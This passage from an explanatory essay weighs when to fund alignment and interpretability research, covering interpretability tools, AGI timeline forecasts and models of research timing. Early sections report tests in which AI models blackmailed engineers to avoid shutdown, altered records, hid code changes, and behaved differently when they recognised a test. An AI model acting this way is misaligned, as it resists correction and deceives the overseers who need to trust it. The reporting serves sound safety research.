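# When to fund long-term alignment and interpretability research, and how AI companies have organised it

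## What alignment and interpretability research is, and why its timing is disputed

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Interpretability research aims to explain what happens inside a trained AI model. AI companies, philanthropic foundations and some governments pay for both, largely out of concern that AI systems may become far more capable before anyone knows how to make them dependable. Much of the research is slow. A general theory of how AI systems pursue goals, or a method for reading a model's internal workings, may take years to become useful, and nobody knows how many years remain before the most powerful systems arrive. Funders have to decide how much research to pay for now, how much to leave for later, and whether to favour long programmes or short projects.

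### Why good behaviour in tests does not settle the matter

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They set up a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units ("neurons") with adjustable connections, and a training process alters the connections until the network performs well. Developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profit groups. Alignment training then pushes the model towards the behaviour its developer wants. Tests check whether this has worked, but they cover only the situations their designers thought of.

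A test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates this. In 2025 its researchers placed AI models in fictional dilemmas, and models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). In one version, the model learned that an employee was about to cripple it, then found emails showing that the same employee was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's shorter post on the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic changed its training, and every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 until that post in May 2026 had a perfect score.

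That is real progress on blackmail. But a follow-up study published on Anthropic's alignment blog, covering a wider range of simulated workplaces, found agents altering records, hiding a change to a program, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human stand-in. A perfect score on the blackmail test is very little evidence that a model will avoid these other behaviours.

A model may also behave well because the situation looks like a test. A 2026 guide to interpretability methods on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic checked for this in its model Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers found internal signs in 8% to 17% of cases that the model had registered the situation as a test. When they suppressed those signs, some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, while deception and power-seeking changed little.

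In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models given the same alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents had discussed. So what a model learns to do on the training examples does not determine what it will do in other situations, where it does most of its work. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a paper from OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues accordingly require alignment to hold beyond the tasks and domains a model meets in training.

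### Looking inside the model

Interpretability offers a second source of evidence. If researchers knew how a network produces its answers, they might be able to predict how it would behave in situations that no test had covered. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

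Some interpretability researchers build models simple enough to understand from the start, and others try to explain why a network made one particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into parts whose function a person can state. Researchers break the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test it. If the test fails, they revise the hypothesis or the way they divided the network. Other researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with a concept, such as "this is a test", and searching for the activity inside the network that corresponds to it.

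Networks sometimes solve problems differently from people. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers worked this out only after the network had learned it.

The review reports that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for dividing up a network. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity, usually spread over many neurons, that each stand for one concept. Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons, in which the first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". With thousands of neurons, there are far too many possible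 patterns for people to map by hand.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding features automatically. It is a second network that takes the model's internal activity at some point, a list of numbers *x*, and rewrites it as a much longer list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero. The rewriting has to preserve enough information to rebuild the original:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

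Each *d* is a fixed direction in the model's activity, and each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present. Because only a few entries may be active at once, researchers hope that each direction will stand for a single concept. But according to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and different teams that mapped the same model got different results.

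A steering vector is a direction *v* in a model's internal activity that is associated with a concept. To change the model's behaviour, researchers replace its activity *x* with *x* + *av*, where the number *a* sets the strength of the change and a negative *a* weakens the concept. They can find *v* by averaging the model's activity over many occasions when the concept is present. When Anthropic tried steering on the blackmail test, strengthening a direction associated with desperation made blackmail more likely, and strengthening one associated with calm made the model more likely to accept its fate.

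Interventions of this kind can also backfire. When Anthropic investigated reckless actions by Mythos Preview, it found that SAE features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had also been using them to reason against the risky action.

### Two distinctions that people often run together

Foundational research seeks general understanding or methods, with no use expected in the current generation of models. Applied safety work is testing, training and monitoring meant to make a current or next model safer. These categories describe the purpose of the work, which is separate from how long it takes. A long-horizon programme is a line of research that will probably run for several years before anyone can use its results, while a short-horizon project should produce something usable within a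 few months to a year or two.

| Work | Purpose | Time until use |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical theory of agency, meaning of what it is for a system to have goals and act on them | Foundational | Long-horizon |
| Full reverse-engineering of a network | Foundational | Long-horizon |
| Training on a written constitution, a developer's statement of how its model should act and why | Applied | Short-horizon |
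| A monitor that watches a deployed model for signs of trouble | Applied | Short-horizon in simple forms, long-horizon in ambitious ones |

The monitor example shows that "foundational" and "long-horizon" are not synonyms. People probably treat them as synonyms because examples like the first three fall where one would expect. Developers can already build a monitor that checks a model's activity against a known direction, much as Anthropic did for signs of test awareness. A monitor that reliably recognised dangerous reasoning of a kind nobody had seen before would serve the same applied purpose, but building it would require a far deeper understanding of networks. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring for such reasoning among the field's goals, and judge that the field still has considerable progress to make on most of them.

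Research into general questions can also be short-term. Li and colleagues used their method to reduce misbehaviour in models they already had, which is applied work. They also asked which specifications make alignment training carry over best to new situations. That is a general question about how networks learn, and they could study it without a programme lasting many years. A long programme can also produce useful results before it is complete. Nobody has fully reverse-engineered a large language model, yet Anthropic used SAEs, a product of that effort, to examine Mythos Preview.

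### What there is to spend, and what the timing question asks

Investment in this research takes four forms: money, researchers' working years, computing power, and the training of new researchers. Some of these can be saved for later more easily than others. A foundation can hold its money and spend it in five years. A researcher's working year can't be saved, although the researcher may be free to change projects later. Computing time on machines a company already owns is lost if nobody uses it, but money set aside for computing can be spent later. Training takes up experienced people's time now and adds to the supply of researchers later. In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord lists foundational research, completing a PhD and training promising students among the activities that produce benefits only after a number of years.

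Few people work on AI safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of the five large AI developers it compared. It also roughly estimated that more than 500 people work full-time on "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models' outputs through training, and 10 to 50 on methods of removing dangerous knowledge from models.

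To state the timing question exactly, let *T* be the date at which AI becomes capable enough to change the world so much that earlier plans no longer take effect as intended. Work that begins at time *t* and needs *d* years to become usable helps only if *t* + *d* comes before *T*. Without knowing *T*, someone with limited money, labour, computing power or training capacity must choose how much to commit at each time *t*, and how to divide it between work with a short *d* and work with a long one. Starting early gives slow research time to mature, while starting late lets researchers use better tools and study the actual systems in question. Ord sets his threshold with this kind of planning in mind, because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to suffer serious disruption.

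### How fast AI is moving, and how far estimates of AGI diverge

*T* is close to what most people mean by the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions of AGI vary, and some forecasts are for related thresholds instead. A person's "timelines" are their probabilities for when AGI, or AI of similar importance, will arrive.

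AI development has sped up in 2026, at least at one leading company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the pace of research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributes some 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

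Some forecasters moved their dates much earlier after this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that the first of these milestones would come before 2029. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change, so much of its uncertainty carries over to the new dates.

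Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government arriving within a year if nothing slows development, according to *Paul Christiano*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published in late November, Erdil put the chance of a runaway acceleration of AI research over the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo's figure is above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

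The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives even later dates. It reports an April and May survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The forecasters' median was 2047.

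Part of the gap comes from the definition. The survey asked about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. An AI could transform AI research well before it met that bar. The survey also predates METR's findings, and there is some reason to think that panels of this kind underestimate the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters slower still. That is a reason to shift the survey's dates earlier, but it does not show by how much, and forecasters who underestimated the last 18 months could still be right about 2040. A funder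 who takes these sources seriously has to plan for a *T* that may be one year away or several decades.

### The main positions

Some researchers want heavy spending on foundational, long-horizon programmes now. Others would put most effort into work that is usable on current or next models, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved some way towards this in 2025 when it gave SAE research a lower priority. Ord favours a portfolio of projects spread across early and late arrival dates. More patient funders would save some of their money for later years. Others would direct today's work towards making the hand-off safe, the point at which people delegate most alignment research to AI systems. Still others would change *T* itself by slowing AI development, among them Lifland and colleagues and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in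 training the company's latest model, as reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

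## What makes research worth more when done early or late

People who take these positions disagree about *T* and about how much an hour of research achieves at different times. Toby Ord addressed the second question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), twelve years before he wrote *Broad Timelines*. (An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects.) He described one effect that makes later work more valuable and four that make earlier work more valuable. The effects apply to different kinds of work, so a mathematician and a teacher could both accept his analysis and still choose to work at different times.

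### Ord's five effects

Ord calls the effect that favours later work nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the less anyone can tell about its form, its likelihood or what would help against it. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may then learn that AI was not the most pressing risk, that she chose the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She could have reduced the risk of such bad luck by waiting. Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research has less than a tenth of the expected value when done early, partly because later researchers may have better tools. That figure is his judgement, not derived from any record of past research. Nearsightedness counts most against narrow technical work, such as a safety method for one design of AI that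 developers may abandon. It counts much less against raising money or gaining political influence, because people can redirect both.

Course setting, by contrast, favours early research. The longer a group works in the wrong direction, the more effort it wastes, so working out the right direction is worth most at the start. Ord's example is a community that trains specialists in one risk when it should have been building more general skills. This is a reason to do strategic research and compare research agendas early. It can also be a reason to do a modest amount of early technical work, if the purpose is to find out whether a suspected problem is real.

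Ord defines self-improvement as a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do that takes little effort to maintain. Someone who earns a degree at 22 has more years to use it than someone who earns it at 50. Ord also includes better time management, more efficient organisations and a lower risk that an organisation will collapse. All of these are worth more early, which favours training and institution-building over direct research.

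Growth is labour used to obtain more labour. Money in the stock market might earn a few per cent a year, enough to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord expects higher returns from movement building, which means persuading people to work on the problem and to recruit others. He thinks a movement could grow by more than 10% a year until most of the easily persuaded people have joined, and that one early hour of this work might produce a hundred hours of work later. He also warns that fast growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

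The benefit from growth depends heavily on how long it can continue. At 15% a year, a movement becomes a hundred times larger in 33 years, but only about one and a half times larger in three. There is some evidence that recruitment has worked in this field. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, cites the funder's surveys and conversations with people who now work on AI risk, which suggest that earlier recruitment efforts had large and predictable effects on them. However, Coefficient Giving has an interest in the answer, and people who stayed in the field may be more inclined than others to credit whatever brought them in.

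Ord's last effect is serial depth, the number of steps that people must take one after another. Builders need to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they can start on the next. If deep and novel research must also be done in sequence, somebody has to begin early, however many people are available later. Ord is less sure about this effect than about the other four. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how that compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

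Ord concluded that people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and leave more of the direct research on specific risks to later decades, with some allowance for serial depth. The best career advice might therefore change from movement building to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work. He did allow for some early technical research, mainly for its side effects. It could show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect, or give fundraisers something concrete to point to.

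### How much time extra researchers can save

Serial depth is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that a programme contains *s* years of steps that cannot overlap, plus *p* person-years of work that *n* researchers can share out. The time it needs to become usable, which the previous section called *d*, is then:

*d* = *s* + *p*/*n*

Take *s* = 4 and *p* = 20.

| Researchers (*n*) | Years needed (*d*) |
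|---|---|
| 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 5 |
| 40 | 4.5 |
| 80 | 4.25 |

Twenty researchers need five years to finish the work. Forty would still need four and a half, and no number of researchers can finish in under four.

If AGI arrives in exactly six years, ten researchers who start today will finish just in time. If the funder waits a year, the programme will need twenty researchers, and if it waits eighteen months it will need forty. Hiring more people can therefore make up for a short delay, but after two years no budget is large enough.

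The formula also favours late starts, because it assumes that forty people divide work as efficiently as ten. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, one participant guesses that a software team's output grows only with the logarithm of its size. By that rule, forty programmers would produce just 23% more than twenty. The participant makes an exception for problems that a small team could solve with a single breakthrough, as happened with public-key encryption. If independent teams each have a chance of finding the breakthrough, adding teams helps roughly in proportion to their number.

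Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, holds that some alignment work can't be sped up by adding people, and this is central to his view of the problem. *A note about differential technological development* presents a deliberately simple model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can divide 900 of those among themselves in five-year chunks, but the other 100 consist of four chunks that take 25 years each. All the chunks can run in parallel, so the whole effort takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away and something brings it two years closer, the effort fails, even if researchers complete all 900 years of divisible work. Soares uses the model to criticise safety research that also speeds up AI development.

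He thinks many people can work in parallel on observing how present-day models behave, but work that depends on having the right concepts is harder to divide. He suggests that, in the worst case, a field needs a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory and are young enough to replace it.

Interpretability probably includes both work that many people can do in parallel and work that must be done in order. Soares can imagine a large number of researchers using transparency tools to study an artificial mind, but a reply to Soares points out that learning how to interpret a given type of network in the first place may have to happen in sequence. A funder could then have plenty of people to label features and still have to wait for a better account of what a feature is.

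Other readers objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering is much easier to divide among many people, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, since nobody knows how to do it even in principle, and that engineers could work on it in large numbers once somebody had supplied the framework. This assumes that alignment needs such a framework. One critic thought rougher methods might be enough for AI of about human ability, which could then help people prepare for the next generation. In that case each step might have a fairly small *s*.

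None of these writers measures *s*. Soares's 25 years and the four in the table are illustrations. The couple of years in Ord's business examples is closer to evidence, but businesses seldom have to invent the concepts they work with. Some non-technical work also has a long lead time. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a strong AI safety community in China, which would probably take a long time to develop.

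### The case for leaving most of the work until later

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that *s* matters much. In his exchange with Dai, he accepts that AI will eventually create problems worth working on, but he thinks solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it and much less on the time spent. In the formula, this means *s* is close to zero, so doubling the staff roughly halves the time. A large effort after the first clear warning could then match a small effort spread over decades. It would probably do better, since people would by then know more, have better tools, and have invested the money they saved by waiting.

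Hanson made an exception for what he and Dai called "foom", in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it takes over the world. There might be few visible signs beforehand, so any preparation would have to come early. Hanson thought foom unlikely. For other dangers, he wanted a few people to keep track of the problem and warn everyone else if they saw it coming. Calls for more did not persuade him, because people in most research fields ask for more money and outsiders can't grant every request.

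Paul Christiano, who did consider alignment urgent, expressed a similar view of early research in a comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture in February 2023. He argued that as the danger comes closer, more people take it seriously and spend money on it, and safety research becomes much more useful. He considered most of the safety community's work "10x+ less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe", although he thought the average gap was smaller. This is close to Ord's figure of less than a tenth, but both are personal estimates, not measurements.

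Christiano inferred from this that faster AI progress could sometimes help safety research. Suppose it takes one year from researchers now but gives them an extra half year near the end, because AI then advances more slowly. They break even if late years are twice as productive as early ones, and gain a great deal if late years are ten times as productive. Even so, he thought that faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful on balance, and that the shift from helpful to harmful had come around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He said he might well change his mind in hindsight if really good safety work turned out to need systems in which people could study the risks directly.

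Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, illustrates why alignment research may be worth more when done later in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. Alignment researchers in the 1970s could have studied industrial robot arms and learned nothing useful. In 2023 they could study how to stop a chatbot from using bad language, but not how to stop an AGI from inventing a superweapon, and had to hope that some lessons would carry over. In the statement Alexander was discussing, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the related claim that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. OpenAI makes its money from capable models, so Altman also had a financial reason to believe this.

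Alexander then questioned how widely the argument applied. The alignment researchers he had spoken to were already fully occupied with existing models. More advanced models would probably have improved their work, but not overwhelmingly, and they would have preferred to understand the current generation before the next one arrived. One of them thought the case for speeding ahead had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

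If AI systems do much of the research in later years, the benefit of today's work depends on how it combines with theirs. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, written in 2025, contrasts two possibilities. If human work simply adds to the total, it will be small compared with the later AI work. If it multiplies what people can get out of AI systems, because someone who knows a subject can supervise them as a professor supervises a graduate student, each unit of early progress might be worth ten later. Christiano's late years would then be productive partly because people had started early.

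### Wei Dai's reasons for urgency

Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, drafted the post on urgency in 2017 in response to Hanson's claim that foom was still the main reason for concern. Dai gives four other reasons, any one of which could be enough:

1. Human property rights may not survive once AIs are far more capable than people, even if many AIs advance together and no single one takes over.
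2. Aligned values are an extra requirement that makes an AI costlier to design and run. If the first human-level AIs lack them, aligned AIs may never catch up.
3. AIs may come to control the economy at a pace that is slow by their standards and fast by ours. Even if property rights hold, people may have little time to solve alignment before human values count for very little.
4. Superintelligent AIs could manipulate people's beliefs and values, through propaganda or invented philosophical arguments for example. A person with perfectly secure property might still need an equally capable, aligned AI to protect their mind.

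These reasons address Hanson's point about foom, but his case for waiting needs a further answer. A gradual loss of control could give plenty of warning, and he could say that people should spend heavily when the warning comes. Dai replied that when to start depends on how hard the problem is and which warning would leave enough time. Dai thought the safest approaches to alignment would require solving hard philosophical problems, which might take a century, in which case starting ten years before AGI would be hopeless. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected people could do plenty of useful work on concrete designs once they saw what the systems looked like. Dai asked why philosophical work couldn't complement that.

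They also disagreed about what a patient funder would be saving. Dai pointed out that a researcher who stays out of alignment today does not create extra researchers for later. A funder can save money, but when the danger is obvious, other people will provide plenty of it and there will still be too few qualified researchers to spend it on. This is a good objection to Hanson's advice. But if qualified people will be scarce, an early funder might do better to train more of them than to pay for direct research, as Ord's growth effect suggests.

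Hanson was also confident in waiting because he thought AGI was not remotely close. Christiano had given a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and 35% within twenty, and Hanson called these crazy, extreme predictions that he would happily bet against. He said that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century, and that on that trend full AGI was a long way off. Dai made little attempt to defend early dates and knew of no really good argument that AGI would arrive within the next few decades.

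### Which premises have aged badly

That part of the exchange is out of date, because nobody can now plan on the assumption that AGI is far off. Lifland and colleagues give odds for the next few years that are far above those Hanson found extreme. A substantial chance of AGI within a few years is enough to defeat the argument for assigning only a handful of people to watch for it, even though human labour is not obsolete and Hanson may yet be right about the dates. Erdil, for one, expects full automation much later.

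Hanson's rule was to have people watch for signs of trouble, then spend heavily once they appeared. Models that blackmail engineers in tests and AI that helps build its successors are the sort of signs those people would have reported. So someone who agreed with Hanson about everything except timing should probably favour a large effort now, whether or not they expect foom. It is still unclear whether money can produce useful research quickly enough.

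By Ord's own reasoning, the balance should by now have shifted some way from growth and course setting towards specialist technical research. In 2014 he relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the median date among the most prominent AI researchers was 2050. He concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years off, and wanted to devote the next decade largely to growth and course setting. That decade ended in 2024, and his current median date for transformative AI is only twelve years away. The shift need not be complete, because he still takes much later dates seriously.

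The Effective Altruism Forum featured Ord's essay this year and asked readers whether the past decade's effort had gone to the right things. One reader thought the movement still had too little talent and power for the problems it had taken on, and had repeatedly taken people and money away from efforts that were helping it grow. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that people may not have followed his advice for the first decade by the time the second began.

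Researchers can now examine a model's internal activity while it misbehaves, though they may learn more from later systems. It is therefore no longer true that early researchers have nothing relevant to study, a claim that was reasonable in 2014 and debatable in 2023. In Christiano's terms, 2026 is already a late year if the shortest forecasts are correct, but still an early one if AGI arrives in 2050.

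Short forecasts have also weakened some of the arguments for starting early. If the philosophical problems need a century of work and AGI is ten years away, starting today will not solve them in time. The same is true of Soares's 25-year chunks. Serial depth is a reason to hurry only while there is still time to finish. After that, the case for a long programme depends on its partial results, the chance that AGI will come late, or the hope that someone will slow AI down or that AI systems will shorten the work.

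### Bostrom's model of a late, short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. If the patient waits, a more skilful surgeon may become available, but the patient may die first. In Bostrom's simplest example, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, thanks to better medicine. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 97%.

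When people can also wait, the pace of safety progress matters. Let *r* be the chance that a launch kills everyone, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before the launch, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. If every year of life counts equally, waiting a little longer raises life expectancy whenever *r* is falling by more than this amount per year:

*m*₀(1 − *r*) − *m*₁

With Bostrom's life expectancies, *m*₀ is 2.5% and *m*₁ is about 0.07%. If *r* is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if safety work can cut *r* by about 1.9 percentage points. Bostrom's fuller versions also discount distant benefits and allow for differences in the quality of life.

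His main model assumes that the rate of safety progress changes sharply when AGI arrives:

| Period | Assumed length | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0 to 20 years, depending on the scenario | Moderate |
| Immediately after AGI becomes available | Weeks to months | Very rapid |
| Next | About a year | Fast |
| After that | Several years | Similar to the rate before AGI |
| From then on | Indefinite | Very slow |

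Bostrom calls the early burst of safety progress once AGI exists a "safety windfall". Researchers can then test the real system and use its abilities in their own work, but progress slows after they solve the easier problems. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years between reaching AGI and deploying it widely. In some scenarios, it is best to hurry towards AGI so that this productive period starts sooner. If safety tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, the length of the pause should depend on their results.

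Bostrom assumes the windfall in his model, so the result doesn't independently support Christiano's view that late years are more productive. He also leaves out the interests of future generations, and counting them could justify much longer delays. He accepts that some pauses could make things worse. One that comes too early may make people less willing to pause when it would help, and a badly enforced one may drive development to less careful groups. Computing power could also build up during a pause and make later progress more abrupt.

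The shortness of the productive period matters most for someone funding research today. The very rapid phase lasts weeks or months, and the fast phase about another year. A programme with four years of steps that must be done one after another will not fit into that time, however many people join it. It has to start years before AGI arrives if its results are to be useful during the pause.

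## How to divide effort between early and late arrival dates

A funder who doesn't know when AGI will arrive has to decide how to divide money between preparing for an early arrival and preparing for a late one. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford) argued that early dates should get a larger share of today's money than their probability alone would suggest. If a late date is nine times as likely as an early one, for example, it should get less than nine times the money. This is because only people working now can help prepare for an early arrival, whereas many others will have time to work on the late case.

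### Why an unlikely date can deserve the next unit of work

The argument depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of money or labour adds less than the one before. Cotton-Barratt expects them because nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Suppose it might take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, with each factor of ten equally likely. Then 10 researcher-years give a 25% chance of solving it, 100 give 50% and 1,000 give 75%. Each step adds 25 percentage points but takes ten times as many researcher-years as the last.

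More generally, let *x*ᵢ be all the work that anyone will have done by arrival date *i*. The chance of having solved the problem by then is:

*S*ᵢ = *a* + *b* log *x*ᵢ

One more unit of work raises *S*ᵢ by about *b*/*x*ᵢ. The extra work only helps if AGI arrives at date *i*, which has probability *p*ᵢ, so its expected value is *b* × *p*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. If *b* is the same for every date, a funder can ignore *b* and compare *p*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ across dates.

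Suppose there is a 10% chance of an early arrival date, by which people will have done 1 unit of work, and a 90% chance of a late one, by which they will have done 20. Another unit is worth 0.1/1 = 0.1 if it goes to the early case and 0.9/20 = 0.045 if it goes to the late one. It is worth more in the early case because the late date is only nine times as likely, while people will have done twenty times as much work by then.

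The early case deserves extra money at first because it has a 10% chance of being the real one but gets only about 5% of the work. It loses this advantage once its total reaches about 2.2 units. After that, a funder should give it one in every ten further units, so total work ends up following the probabilities.

### The estimates Cotton-Barratt collected

Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as the 20 years after 2015 and "later" as the 50 years after that. He also allowed for nearsightedness, since people can better judge what will be useful in the near future. With *n* for the relevance of present work, the value of early work relative to late work is:

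(*p*₍early₎/*p*₍late₎) × (*n*₍early₎/*n*₍late₎) × (*x*₍late₎/*x*₍early₎)

He asked researchers at his institute to estimate each ratio.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work by arrival, late to early | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done, late to early | 5 | 3 | 1–10 |

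The first three medians multiply to 3.3, so a unit of early work would do about three times as much good as a unit of late work.

This calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much work people do later. Cotton-Barratt therefore tried the opposite extreme, in which research attracts more research and the total grows exponentially. Adding 1% to the total now then keeps it 1% higher permanently. Under logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever AGI arrives, so a funder need only consider how much work has already been done. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes late work about 1.5 times as valuable as early work.

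He thought reality was probably somewhere between the two models. He saw in them a weak reason to want more work on early dates, and a stronger reason to doubt that work on either case was worth hundreds of times more than work on the other. He also concluded that people preparing for a late date should aim mainly to attract more attention and more researchers, which supports spending on training.

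Cotton-Barratt's early window closes in 2035. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, so their main case is an early arrival, which most of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought unlikely. The earlier date raises the value of early work, but the field has also grown, which lowers that value. Cotton-Barratt's method is still useful, but the 2015 numbers are too old to base decisions on.

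### When late work comes out ahead

Cotton-Barratt warned that the assumption of logarithmic returns was doing a lot of the work. The same example with other assumptions shows how much:

| How the chance of success grows | Next early unit | Next late unit |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to total work | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| With the square root of total work | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| With the logarithm of total work | 0.1 | 0.045 |

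The figures leave out constants that are the same for both dates. If returns don't diminish, crowding doesn't matter and the funder should back the more likely date. Even if returns diminish as a square root, late work is worth twice as much as early work. The case for early work therefore depends on returns diminishing almost as fast as logarithmic returns do. That is plausible for a problem of completely unknown difficulty, but less so for a new line of research that needs a minimum number of people before it produces anything.

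Work for one date may also help at the other. Let *s* be the share of early-date work that remains useful at the late date, and *u* the share of late-date work that is ready in time for the early one. A unit of work aimed at the early date is worth 0.1 + 0.045*s*, and one aimed at the late date is worth 0.045 + 0.1*u*. If *s* and *u* are both 1, each unit is worth 0.145, so it doesn't matter which date the researchers aim for.

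*s* should usually be larger than *u*, because a monitoring method that exists in 2028 will still exist in 2040, while a programme due to finish in 2035 can offer only partial results in 2028. Forethought points out that work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community that can move on to other problems, even when the method becomes obsolete. But *s* could be low for tools that depend on the details of present models. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before Ord wrote *Broad Timelines*, and he expects the core technology to change a great deal again by 2035 if transformative AI has not arrived by then.

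Serial depth can reverse the result. The 20 units of late work include work that people will do in the 2030s, which cannot replace the opening steps of a programme that has to start now. If only 2 of the 20 units will go to those steps, then by the same rule another unit spent on them is worth 0.9/2 = 0.45, more than four times as much as a unit of early work.

### Does early AGI offer the most leverage?

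Leverage is how much a given effort changes the outcome if a particular arrival date turns out to be correct. In a January 2026 note for Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor dispute the common assumption that leverage is highest for early dates. They agree that early arrival would mean fewer people working on the problem and greater danger, but argue that people overlook how good the future would be if AI did not take over.

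Let *q* be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and *v* the value of the future if people do avoid one. The expected value of the future is *q* × *v*, and there are two ways to raise it:

- Preventing takeover raises *q*, and is worth the increase in *q* multiplied by *v*.
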